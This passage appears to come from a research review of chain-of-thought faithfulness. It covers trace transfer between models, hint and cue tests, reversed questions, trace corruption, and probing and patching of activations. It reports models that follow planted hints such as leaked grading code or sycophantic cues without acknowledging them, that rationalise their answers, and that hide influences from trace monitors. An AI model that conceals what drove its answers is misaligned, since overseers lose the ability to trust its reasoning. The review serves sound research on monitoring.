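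|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | How often the receiver reaches the sender's answer | 96.6% | 80.5% | Task |
| Usefulness | Share of the receiver's errors that a correct trace repairs | 73.2% | 74.0% | Receiver |
| Harm | Share of the receiver's correct answers that a sabotaged trace overturns | 49.2% | 29.9% | Sender |

Reliability was higher on arithmetic questions than on science and commonsense questions. This may be because arithmetic steps lead to one value, or because receivers already had their own answers to the other questions. Some of the agreement may also come from receivers copying the answer, since senders were told to state it on a final line.

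The harm measure gives better evidence that receivers use the reasoning steps. Each sender was told to rewrite its own trace to include a serious error and leave out the final answer. These traces overturned about half of the receivers' correct answers on GSM8K. The effect ranged from 15% for traces from a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model to 77% for those from Phi4-Reasoning, partly because the DeepSeek-R1 model often returned a correct trace instead of adding an error. Larger receivers were not reliably harder to mislead. Llama3.1-70B was easier to mislead than Phi4-14B on all four benchmarks.

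The usefulness scores need some caution, because a trace that only shows a model how to format its answer would count as useful reasoning. Gemma3-12B appears to gain more than any other receiver on ARC, a set of science questions, where traces repaired 95% of its errors. But it had answered only 50 of 757 questions correctly without a trace. Guessing among four options would have given about 190 correct answers, so the model was probably failing to give its answers in the required format.

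Roytburg and colleagues found that the ranking of senders does generalise across receivers. They collected about 84,000 traces from 12 reasoning models and gave progressively longer prefixes to two weaker models from different families, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B. A sender's score was the weaker models' average accuracy over the whole length of the trace. The two receivers produced almost the same ranking of senders, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would be the same order). A third receiver, OLMo-3-7B, gave a largely similar one. The ranking changed little when Roytburg and colleagues used only prefixes that did not yet contain the answer.

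The most accurate sender, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh of the 12. Its traces are fairly short, and a weak model may need steps that a strong one can skip. But Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, which were also among the four most accurate models, ranked first and third. Across all senders, accuracy had only a weak negative correlation with the transfer score (−0.39).

Aggarwal and colleagues, by contrast, found that receivers hardly agreed on which senders were most useful, probably because the four senders were too similar to rank. On GSM8K, the senders' usefulness differed by only 6 points, while the receivers' differed by 50.

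### Does it help to be in the same family?

In *Reasoning Relay*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether one model can continue another's reasoning. Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-70B began solutions to 5,000 competition-style problems. A smaller model from each family, Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.1-8B, then each continued the traces from both starting models. Lu and colleagues conclude that a shared family plays a decisive role in whether this works.

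Their figures give little support to this. Llama-3.1-8B is the stronger receiver, even when continuing Gemma's traces. Given three-quarters of the trace, it solved 63.8% of the problems, while Gemma-3-1B solved 55.3%. Lu and colleagues also point out that Gemma-3-1B solved only 36.2% of the problems when given the first quarter of a Llama trace, but it solved 36.3% with no help, so the trace did no harm.

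Because both receivers continued both senders' traces, averaging the pairs cancels out the differences in strength:

| Part of the trace supplied | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 42.0% | 39.9% |
| First half | 48.1% | 45.9% |
| First three-quarters | 52.7% | 52.9% |

Sharing a family added about two percentage points early in the trace and nothing later. The test included only two families, so even that gain may reflect something else about these particular models.

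Li and Goyal also found no advantage for closely related models. They gave each model the beginning of a correct trace from DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B or QwQ-32B for problems it had solved at most once in eight attempts. On the mathematics problems that were hard for all ten models in this test, no model solved more than 9.2%. Qwen3-1.7B was distilled from Qwen3-235B, but did no better with that model's traces than with those from DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ-32B.

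This seems to conflict with the success of partial traces in the study by Cheng and colleagues, but the two studies used different problems. Li and Goyal kept only problems that the receiving model could rarely solve. A partial trace can apparently help a model with a problem it could almost solve, but it does not give the model the ability to do the remaining steps.

Models from the same family can also respond very differently to unexpected text. In another test, Li and Goyal interrupted a model's reasoning with part of a trace it had written for a different question. Qwen3-1.7B still reached the right answer 98.4% of the time. AM-Thinking-32B, built by another group on Qwen2.5, did so only 33.4% of the time, although it was the best of the 15 models at solving mathematics problems without interruption. Small Qwen2.5 models trained on AM-Thinking's correct traces had the same weakness,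 and reinforcement learning then removed most or all of it. How a model handles inserted reasoning therefore depends heavily on its later training, which can't be inferred from its family name.

### People as readers

Pal and colleagues asked whether traces that work for other models also work for people. Fifteen researchers in computer science or healthcare each saw five MedCalc-Bench problems and rated the traces on clarity, ease of following and their own confidence that they had understood. The traces came from GPT-OSS, DAPO and two ensembles. Ratings rose more clearly with consistency than with accuracy. The raters preferred the ensemble in which QwQ and DAPO wrote the sentences and GPT-OSS chose among them. It scored about 1.6 points higher for clarity than GPT-OSS's own traces, on a five-point scale.

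Four kinds of trace are too few to establish a correlation. The significance tests also overstate the evidence. They use 375 pairs of ratings per comparison, but 15 people rating traces for five problems each can give only 75 ratings for each kind of trace, so the pairs cannot all be independent. GPT-OSS wrote its traces at its lowest reasoning setting, and readers may have disliked their brevity.

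The participants also did not have to use the traces, because many lacked the medical knowledge to do so. Their ratings therefore measure plausibility, and people can feel that they have understood a trace when they have not. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025, *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*) tested this with 80 participants and traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B on easy arithmetic problems. The researchers deleted one sentence at a time and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the later sentence's meaning changed, they counted the deleted sentence as a cause. Participants then had to pick the cause from four earlier sentences.

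Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. On half of the questions, at least 50% of the participants chose the same sentence, but that choice was right only about 40% of the time. Participants averaged 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 20.9% on Qwen3-32B's, so readers' success with one model's traces may not carry over to another's.

In one question, James runs three 60-metre sprints, three times a week, and the later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right choice of earlier sentence was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because the model began its next sentence differently when that remark was deleted. A reader might well pick the earlier sentence that mentions the 60 metres, but deleting it made no difference, presumably because the model could still find the number in the question.

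A stock phrase can thus change what a model writes next without contributing to the arithmetic. The low scores show that people are poor at telling which parts of a trace produced the others, but not that they misread the calculation. A high rating for clarity is not evidence that a reader can tell which parts produced the others.

### Why agreement says little about the computation

When one model's trace helps another model solve a problem, the trace must contain information in a form that other models can use. If a Llama model solves a problem with the help of GPT-OSS's setup, for example, the useful part of the text cannot be in a code that only GPT-OSS can use. This is evidence that the words have their ordinary meaning, a question that the theory of written reasoning leaves open. The evidence is stronger when the two models have different training histories, since models that learned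 from the same traces might share unusual ways of using words.

Even if a second model uses information in a reasoning trace, the model that wrote the trace may not have relied on it. To find out whether the original model needed a line such as "17 × 6 = 102", researchers have to change the trace and see what that model does.

Successful transfer also does not show that the two models compute in the same way. If the trace already contains "17 × 6 = 102", the receiving model only has to add 5, which a person, a pocket calculator and a language model can all do in different ways. The multiplication, where two models would have been most likely to differ, is already done. A failed transfer is just as hard to interpret, because the receiving model may have the same mechanism but be thrown off by the answer format or unfamiliar text.

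When several models make the same unusual mistake, they may share a faulty method or have copied the mistake. In these experiments the models had all read the same text, so copying is the obvious explanation. If five models are asked for 17 × 6 + 5, read "17 × 6 = 112" in the trace and all answer 117, the mistake came from the trace, and the models may have nothing in common except the ability to add 5. The same mistake would be more informative if the models made it without sharing a trace, although they might still have learned it from the same training data.

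## Changing the question or the trace to test whether the stated reasoning is used

Researchers test whether a model used its stated reasoning in two ways. They add something to the question and check whether the trace mentions its influence, or they alter the trace and check whether the answer changes. These tests need only text, so researchers have been able to run them on dozens of models from many developers.

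### Planting a hint in the question

A hint test has four steps:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question. Suppose it picks C.
2. The researcher asks again and adds a hint towards another option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A.
3. If the model now picks A, the hint probably changed its answer. The researcher sets all other cases aside.
4. A second language model, the judge, reads the new trace and decides whether it acknowledges the hint.

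In an early version of this test from 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples whose answers were all the same letter. Pan and colleagues report that the models then wrote logical-sounding arguments that hid the real cause of their answers. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They used six kinds of hint and found that models often followed a hint without mentioning it.

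Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, measured how often open-weight models acknowledged hints of these kinds after following them:

| Hint | What the model sees | Traces that acknowledge it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | An earlier turn, written by the researchers, in which the model has already answered A | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | The user thinks the answer is A | 53.9% |
| Metadata | A block of data about the question lists A as the answer | Between 53.9% and 77.7% |
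| Grader | Leaked grading code accepts only A | 77.7% |
| Unethical | A message that the model has gained unauthorised access and that the answer is A | 79.4% |
| Visual pattern | A black square marks the answer in ten examples and option A in the new question | Left out of the comparison |

Models acknowledged hints that involved breaking rules most often and hints that involved social pressure least often, whereas Young had expected them to acknowledge obvious hints more often than subtle ones. Some models were far below the average. Step-3.5-Flash acknowledged 13.9% of the consistency hints it followed and GPT-OSS-120B 16.7%, while Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged 24.2% of the sycophancy hints.

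Anthropic later wrote in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, that recent Claude models rarely used such clues, which would leave the test with little to score. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had an automated research system rerun the test under human direction. *Hint Based CoT Faithfulness Evals Still Mostly Work* reports the results for ten Claude models, ten GPT models, four Gemini models and six open-weight reasoning models. All 30 still followed wrong hints some of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, chose the option marked with a black square on 24% of the questions where that option was wrong.

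All 30 models also acknowledged wrong hints more often than correct ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of this gap comes from the test's design, which gives a correct hint only on questions that the model first got wrong. The model may solve such a question on the second attempt without using the hint. After the researchers removed every question that a model sometimes got right without a hint, the gap was still 19 points. This may be because a wrong answer is harder to argue for without citing the hint.

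The open-weight models acknowledged hints most often, and GPT-5 did so fairly often. The GPT-5.6 models rarely did, although they followed wrong hints more than most. This ranking is uncertain because users see only a summary of the traces from the GPT, Gemini and newest Claude models, and the summary may leave out a hint that the trace mentions.

The faithfulness score also depends on the judge. Redwood could not reproduce Chen and colleagues' figures for DeepSeek-R1 in its rerun. R1 followed wrong hints much less often than they had reported, and the main judge, Claude Opus 4.8, rated its traces as far more faithful. Claude 3 Opus, a judge from the period of the original study, gave the same traces a score close to the published one.

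In one of these traces, R1 considers an 87-year-old patient who understands her situation and refuses insulin. It repeatedly concludes that doctors should respect her refusal, but then notes that the leaked code accepts only a court-appointed guardian and gives the guardian as its answer. Opus 4.8 called the trace faithful because the answer depended on the code, but Claude 3 Opus called it unfaithful because R1 had argued against using the code.

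R1's reply to the user then defended the guardian without mentioning the code. This pattern is common in open-weight models. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found hint-related keywords in the trace but not in the answer text in 55.4% of 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced the model. Reading only the answer will therefore reveal much less acknowledgement than reading the trace.

### Cues that arrive through a tool

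A model that works as an agent also reads emails, files and search results, any of which may reveal what the user would like to hear. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models from eight families with 5,000 prompts of this kind. In one scenario, a county board votes on resettling Afghan refugees, and a cue reveals whether the user is liberal or conservative. The cue appears, with the same wording, either in the user's message or in the output of a tool, and it either states the preference or leaves the model to infer it from raw material such as emails.

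The judge looked for more than a mention of the cue. The trace had to state an intention to tailor the answer to the preference. Gema and colleagues then combined two rates:

unverbalised adoption = cue-following rate × (1 − share of cue-following answers whose trace states the intention)

If a model follows the cue in 50% of cases and states its intention to do so in 60% of those, it follows the cue without stating that intention in 20% of all cases (0.5 × 0.4).

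All 15 models stated the intention more often for cues from the user than for cues from a tool, and more often for explicit preferences than for implied ones. But the difference between user and tool cues ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Every model was also more likely to adopt a cue without saying so when it came from a tool, by 3 points (Gemma 4-E4B) to 21 points (Qwen 3.5-27B).

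This is some of the best evidence that a faithfulness finding can hold across families, because every model had the same prompts and the same judge. The direction of the effect generalises, but an estimate of its size from OLMo would have been badly wrong for GLM. When Gema and colleagues repeated the scoring with a judge from another family, the main findings held, but every model appeared more open and some changed places in the ranking.

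Attempts to fix the problem generalised less well. Telling models to attribute all relevant information to its source narrowed the gap between unverbalised adoption of tool cues and of user cues in seven models, but widened it in four, including all three Gemma models. In the three Qwen models, the gap narrowed mostly because unverbalised adoption of user cues rose. More reasoning effort reduced unverbalised adoption in both GPT-OSS models but made little difference in DeepSeek V4 Pro or Inkling.

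### Asking the same question both ways round

Tests with planted hints don't show how often traces mislead when there is no planted hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of questions, such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", for which exactly one answer should be yes.

Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no in 198 of 200 attempts when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro in Argentina. In one trace it correctly reasoned that a place in the northern hemisphere cannot be south of one in the southern hemisphere. When asked whether the Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River, it still answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. In one of those traces, it argued that "south of" is not meaningful for places on different continents.

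The study used 4,834 pairs of questions, with ten answers to each question. A pair counted as unfaithful only if it met three conditions. Accuracy on the two versions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. The model's answers to that type of question, such as which of two books is longer, had to lean towards yes or no by at least 5 points overall. And that lean had to be towards the wrong answer on the version with lower accuracy.

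| Developer | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o-mini 13.49%, ChatGPT-4o 0.49%, GPT-4o 0.37% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku 7.42%, 3.7 Sonnet 1.84%, 3.5 Sonnet 0.45%, 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning 0.04% or 0.25% |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro 6.54%, 2.5 Flash 2.17%, 2.5 Pro 0.14% |
| Alibaba | Qwen 32B 4.50% |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 70B (no instruction training) 3.25%, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct 2.09% |
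| DeepSeek | V3 1.23%, R1 0.37% |

The two figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning are for limits of 1,024 and 64,000 reasoning tokens. The model more often declined to answer for lack of information at the lower limit, and sometimes invented a reason to say yes or no at the higher one.

The rates for OpenAI's three models span almost the whole range in the table, so family is a poor predictor of a model's rate. Training for reasoning may matter more. R1 had a lower rate than V3, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a lower rate with extended reasoning than without it. Arcuschin and colleagues found a similar difference on problems from the Putnam mathematics competition, where they looked for correct answers that rested on an unacknowledged illogical step. In one case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tested only n = 2, found that it failed, and then claimed that "careful examination" had ruled out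 every n from 2 upwards. For Anthropic, DeepSeek and Qwen, the reasoning model took fewer such shortcuts than the ordinary one.

Contradictory answers might still come from faithful reasoning if changing the order of a question leads the model to recall different facts. This could explain many of the cases, since the facts changed but the style of argument did not in a median of 52% of unfaithful pairs. In a median of 18%, however, the model used a different argument without the selective changes in facts that would suggest different recall.

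### What the percentages count

Tests with reversed questions find unfaithful reasoning at rates of 0.04% to 13%, while hint tests often find that models fail to acknowledge a third or more of the hints they follow. The rates differ mainly because the two kinds of study divide by different totals. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with hints, changes its answer because of the hint on 50 of them, and acknowledges the hint in 10 of those. The hint test gives an omission rate of 80%, but the model left out a hint it had followed on only 4% of all the questions.

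| Study | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Young | Traces that acknowledge the hint | Answers that the hint influenced |
| *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* | Traces that acknowledge the hint | All answers to questions with a hint |
| Gema and colleagues | Answers that follow the cue while the trace states no intention to do so | All eligible answers with a cue |
| Arcuschin and colleagues | Pairs with systematically contradictory answers | All pairs |

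In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), models acknowledged a majority's opinion in 54.5% of traces but followed it in only 9.1% of answers. They acknowledged the user's opinion in 43.6% of traces and followed it in 45.5% of answers. A model can easily mention a hint that it is about to reject, so the acknowledgement rate across all traces is a poor measure of hidden influence.

The reversed-question test is also deliberately strict and detects only a leaning strong enough to produce wrong answers repeatedly. When Arcuschin and colleagues removed ambiguous questions from an earlier version, the range fell from 3.2–19.6% to 0.04–13.5%.

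Rates from different studies are therefore not comparable, even when the studies all call their measure faithfulness. Model families can only be compared within a single study, and even then, closed models that show only summaries of their reasoning are hard to compare.

### Cutting short or corrupting the trace

A model that acknowledges every hint may still have reached its answer before it wrote the trace. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested for this by cutting the trace off after each sentence and making the model answer immediately. If a model asked for 17 × 6 + 5 gives 107 even when its trace stops before the multiplication, the remaining steps probably did not determine the answer. Lanham and colleagues call such reasoning post hoc, but point out that it can still be faithful, because a model that worked out 107 immediately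 may then correctly describe how it did so.

*Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared instruction-tuned, reasoning and distilled models on analytical and commonsense questions. It found that the three types of model relied on their traces in different ways, and that a trace's influence on the answer did not always go together with its faithfulness.

Other researchers damage the trace and let the model continue. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) did this in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* with nine open-weight models, including distilled Qwen and Llama models, Phi-4, EXAONE and QwQ. They took problems that every model could solve, stopped each trace at one of five points and made one of seven changes, such as inserting random characters, a paragraph from Wikipedia, a false mathematical fact or a wrong step.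 The model then continued the changed trace eight times, and they counted it as robust if at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer.

The models nearly always recovered, and what they wrote next shows that they were not ignoring their traces. When a paragraph about the end of slavery appeared in its reasoning on an algebra problem, one model noted that the text was about the Civil War and went back to its two-digit number. After a change, models were also more likely to express doubt, usually for about five sentences, and the Wikipedia text lengthened the rest of the reasoning by 53% to 665%. An unchanged answer can therefore mean that the model read the damaged step and repaired it.

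Paraphrasing a trace while keeping its meaning lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change. The paraphrase removed phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", and the models then continued in the same confident tone. Sentences expressing doubt made up 15.3% of ordinary traces but only 7.6% of what the models wrote after a paraphrase. Seven of the nine models also wrote traces that were 22 to 62% shorter, while Llama-Nemotron-8B and Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus wrote traces more than three times as long. Models from all these families recovered from errors, but paraphrasing affected the length of their traces differently.

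A model may also fail to follow an altered step because it cannot carry it out. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) tested whether models' final answers followed from edited intermediate structures. When the models could pass the structure to a tool that did the final calculation, the faithfulness gap fell below 0.03 in most settings, so much of the apparent unfaithfulness had come from difficulty with the calculation.

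A change to the trace can also affect a model's answer without appearing in the model's explanation of it. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted text into models' traces, which changed their outputs. When the researchers asked for an explanation of the change, the models' explanations did not acknowledge the inserted text in over 90% of cases with extreme hints.

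### Measuring the importance of one sentence

Cutting a trace short can miss a sentence that matters only because of what it leads to. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, therefore let the model finish its reasoning both with and without a given sentence, 100 times each. If S is the sentence, A the final answer when the model keeps S, T a replacement sentence and A′ the final answer after T, then

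importance(S) = D_KL[ p(A′ | T differs in meaning from S) ‖ p(A) ].

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution of answers is from another. It is 0 when they are identical.

One of the problems is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 20, but the first binary digit is a zero that does not count, so the answer is 19. In one trace, the reasoning leads towards 20 until sentence 13, which introduces a plan to convert the number to decimal first.

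Suppose, with invented figures, that 80 of 100 continuations after this sentence end in 19 and 20 end in 20. Without the sentence, the model writes something with a similar meaning in 50 of 100 runs, and the calculation leaves these out. Of the other 50 runs, 20 end in 19 and 30 end in 20. The importance of the sentence is then

0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.8) + 0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.2) ≈ −0.28 + 0.66 = 0.38.

If the score had included the 50 similar runs, and those runs had ended in 19 as often as the original, it would have been only 0.10, because the model would have written the missing sentence again. In the real trace, accuracy rose sharply after sentence 13. Making the model answer immediately would not have shown this rise, because the model had not yet done the conversion.

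An idea can also return much later in the trace. *Thought Branches* (2025) calls a sentence resilient if researchers have to intervene many times to keep its content from coming back. The paper's revised measure of importance compares the original with traces in which that content never appears.

Bogdan and colleagues studied 20 traces from a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Sentences containing plans or doubts were more important than those containing recalled facts or calculations, probably because the plan determined which calculations followed. They found the same pattern in a Llama model, but it was also trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces and tested on the same ten problems, so the shared teacher could explain the match. A stronger test would use a model trained by reinforcement learning on its own attempts.

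Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, altered the model instead of the text. They trained it to forget the information in one step, then checked whether it still gave the same answer when it did not write out its reasoning. If the answer changed, the model had relied on stored information that matched the step. Answers changed frequently across four models and four sets of multiple-choice questions. The steps that mattered by this measure did not match those that people found plausible.

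### Is a trace that omits the hint still an explanation?

Barez and colleagues argued in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025) that people should not rely on traces alone and should check them against what happens inside the model. Zaman and Srivastava replied in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) that much of the evidence against traces comes from hint tests, which treat an incomplete account as a false one, even though any short text must leave out most of what a network computes.

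They first reproduced the usual result with two Llama models and one Gemma model. When a hint changed the answer, at least 80% of the traces failed to acknowledge it. They then applied other tests to the same traces. Replacing the trace with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for Llama-3.2-3B. Unlearning individual steps changed that model's answer in at least half of the cases they could test. Gemma-3-4B looked more faithful than the Llama models when the trace was replaced with dots and less faithful when steps were unlearned, so which family looks more faithful can depend on the test.

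They also had the models answer each question 128 times. Their measure, faithful@k, is the probability that at least one of k traces acknowledges the hint. If n traces followed the hint and c of them acknowledged it,

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k traces from n. With n = 10 and c = 2, the score is 0.2 for one trace and 1 − 70/210 ≈ 0.67 for four. For the hint about the professor, Gemma came close to 0.9 with 16 traces, while the two Llama models stayed below 0.5. Hints in metadata or black squares hardly improved with more traces.

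Zaman and Srivastava interpret the rise as a sign that the traces were incomplete rather than unfaithful. This is the weakest part of their case, because the chance of at least one acknowledgement rises with the number of attempts, k, whenever the acknowledgement rate is above zero. A model that acknowledges the hint only 13% of the time would have about a 90% chance of acknowledging it at least once in 16 independent attempts. A person who reads one trace would still have an 87% chance of not learning about the hint.

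Their mediation analysis is more persuasive. It separates a hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the trace. Suppose the model gives the hinted answer a 10% probability without the hint. Adding the hint but keeping the old trace raises this to 30%, a direct effect of 20 points. Removing the hint but supplying the trace the model wrote when it saw the hint gives 35%, an indirect effect of 25 points.

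For the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero in all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the traces did not acknowledge the professor. The traces therefore did more than justify a decision the model had already made. The relative size of the direct and indirect effects varied by model and task. The direct effect was larger for Gemma on two sets of questions, and the indirect effect was larger for Llama-3-8B on two. With the metadata hint, Qwen3-32B had a negative indirect effect, meaning the trace made the hinted answer less likely.

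Their judge was poor at recognising acknowledgements, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. But their conclusions held when they repeated the tests with dots and unlearning on traces that did not even contain the words of the hint.

The two sides partly measure different things. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) treats necessity, sufficiency and completeness as separate requirements for a faithful trace. A trace meets the necessity requirement if the model uses it, but it can still leave out information from the prompt that affected the answer. Changing the trace tests for necessity, while planting a hint tests for completeness.

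The teacher's hint for 17 × 6 + 5 shows why both matter. The model may use the line "17 × 6 = 112" to reach 117, so that deleting it would change the answer. But a reader would think the model had multiplied wrongly, when it had deferred to the teacher. Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission does not prove the trace was unused, but their results do not show that a reader can rely on the trace to learn why the model gave its answer.

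In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, suggests treating the trace as a scratchpad that helps a model with long or complicated tasks, not as an account of its thinking. This would also explain some cases where a trace omits a hint the model used. *Unfaithful Chain of Thought as Nudged Reasoning* argues that statements in a trace usually serve a purpose, and that mentioning a hint may not help the model reach its answer. If so, a monitor that looks for steps the model needs should work better than one that looks for admissions that it used a hint.

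### The objection to calling it thought

Kambhampati and colleagues object to reading a trace as thought. Their position paper, *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), argues that intermediate tokens may have no meaning people can interpret. It criticises researchers who see an "aha moment" in DeepSeek-R1's text or treat a longer trace as a sign of more effort. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) makes the related argument that what it calls "reasonless" intermediate tokens are effective. Training on invalid traces tests this idea directly. If a model improved as much from invalid steps as from valid ones, the validity of the steps could not be what helped it.

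*State over Tokens* (2025) accepts part of the objection. It describes the tokens as a state that the model carries from one pass to the next, and argues that we should not infer their role from how they read in English. This fits the theoretical argument that long calculations need a trace, which does not depend on what the words mean.

The experiments with altered traces suggest that models respond to both meaning and wording. A model that identifies a paragraph as about the Civil War, or explains why an inserted fact is false, is responding to what the words mean. The transfer of partial solutions between families also suggests that models use the meaning. But paraphrasing does harm, so wording affects the result even when the meaning stays the same. The word "wait" probably works partly as a signal to start checking. When von Recum and colleagues added it directly after the start of an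 unrelated train of thought, early in the trace, the share of logic problems on which models recovered rose by 20.5 percentage points.

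## Comparing the trace with activations inside one model

Changing a written step can show whether it affects the answer, but not what the network computed when it wrote the step. Researchers who have access to a model's activations can look there for the quantities that the trace mentions. For the sum 17 × 6 + 5, they might find any of the following:

| In the trace | In the activations | Possible explanation |
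|---|---|---|
| "17 × 6 = 102" | 102 just before the model writes it, and 107 later | The model computes the steps as it writes them |
| "17 × 6 = 102" | 107 before the model has written 102 | The model had the answer early and may not need the steps |
| "17 × 6 = 112" | 102 | The model computed the right product but wrote another, perhaps because of the teacher's hint |
| "17 × 6 = 102" | "A bit over 100" and "ends in 7", but no 102 | The model used another method, or the tool missed 102 |

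A match between the trace and the activations is informative only if the value appears in the activations before it appears in the text. Once the model has written 102, later activations will contain it simply because the trace is part of the model's input.

### Probes for a value or an answer

Researchers can train a probe to predict the final answer as well as an intermediate value such as 102. If the probe predicts the final answer, 107, while the model is still writing "17 × 6", the activations contained information about the answer before the model wrote the steps that seem to produce it.

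Kudo and colleagues concluded from their arithmetic probes that models compute results step by step as they write. But Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas found that the activations may still hold the correct solution when the written trace fails, as cited in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (Dura, Öztürk and Tekir, 2026).

Neither finding shows that the model uses what the probe reads. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, (102, 6), and the rest of the network gives the first number a weight of 0. A probe that gives it a weight of 1 will read 102 perfectly, although 102 has no effect on what the model writes.

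Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, report what looks like an extreme case of unused information. They gave Gemma-2-9B strings of brackets and asked it which closing bracket comes next. The trace counts the brackets that are still open. Probes recovered this count with 82.0% accuracy, but the model got 0.0% of the answers right.

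This evidence is weaker than it seems. The count appears in the trace at the end of each step, where the researchers took the activations, so the probe may have detected a number already in the text. The count also doesn't determine the answer, which depends on the type of bracket. A model guessing among a few types of bracket would sometimes be right, so a score of exactly zero suggests a problem with the format of its answers.

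A probe can also succeed by detecting something that only accompanies the property being studied. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-14B 250 questions from each of three benchmarks. LogiQA represented deductive reasoning, ARC inductive reasoning, and αNLI, which asks for the best explanation of two observations, abductive reasoning. A probe at layer 32 of 40 told the three benchmarks apart with 100% accuracy. The paper concludes that the probe detected task format, although many researchers would take its accuracy as evidence that the model has a separate internal mode for each kind of reasoning.

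However, the questions also differed in vocabulary, style and number of options. Sahoo and colleagues removed everything in the activations that they could predict from the dataset, the number of options and the length of the response. The probe's accuracy then fell to about 33.5%, and chance is 33.3%.

The design made this drop inevitable, because each kind of reasoning came from exactly one dataset, and removing the information about the dataset also removed any information about the kind of reasoning. The result shows that the original 100% was no evidence for separate modes, but it doesn't show that the model lacks them. A better test would take each kind of reasoning from several datasets and try the probe on a dataset left out of its training.

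A separate test by Sahoo and colleagues avoids this circularity. They added the direction that separates two of the supposed modes to the model's activations, and compared its effect with that of 20 random directions. Their p-value of 0.286 means that five of the random directions did at least as well. The probe had therefore found a direction with no clear role in how the model reasons. All of these results come from activations at the end of the prompt, with the model's long reasoning mode switched off, so they are weak evidence about what happens during a long trace.

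### Patching activations from a trace

Activation patching can test whether the model uses the information in its activations. In the running example, one could save some activations from a run that contains "17 × 6 = 102" and insert them into a run in which the model has to answer immediately. If this makes the model more likely to answer 107, the inserted activations carried useful information.

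The run with a trace is longer than the run without one, so most tokens in the trace have no counterpart in the other run. Dura and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-0.5B 32 short word problems, once after an example with worked steps and once after an example with only an answer. Both examples contained the phrase "The answer is". For each token of the trace, they took the output of one attention head and inserted it into the answer-only run at the same point, immediately after that phrase.

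They measured the effect on the margin M, which is the score of the correct answer token minus the highest score of any other token. The share of the margin that patching recovers is

(M_patched − M_no trace) / (M_trace − M_no trace).

If the margin is 6 with the trace, −2 without it and 2 after patching, patching has recovered half of the difference.

Inserting the output of one head at a time had no meaningful effect. Dura and colleagues then grouped the trace tokens by part of speech, picked the three most influential heads for each group, and inserted all of their outputs together. This clearly moved the model towards the answers it gave with a trace. Activations from a different problem's trace had a weaker effect, and random activations did not reproduce the effect. The heads therefore carried both problem-specific and more general information.

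They also switched off the selected heads to see whether the model needed them:

| Heads switched off | Accuracy with a trace | Direct answers | Bare equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6% | 31.3% | 34.4% |
| Chosen by patching from the trace | 0.0% | 12.5% | 9.4% |
| Chosen by their response to random activations | 12.5% | 6.3% | 18.8% |
| Chosen at random | 37.5% | 15.6% | 34.4% |

The selected heads clearly matter, but not only for reasoning in a trace. Without them, the model also failed at equations such as 14 + 312, left out the phrase that introduces the answer, and mixed up the example with the question. Removing heads that merely respond strongly to any disturbance did almost as much damage. The difference between 0.0% and 12.5% is only four of the 32 problems. The method is also slow. Patching one token position took about 30 seconds on one GPU, so a 1,000-token trace would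 take more than eight hours even in this very small model.

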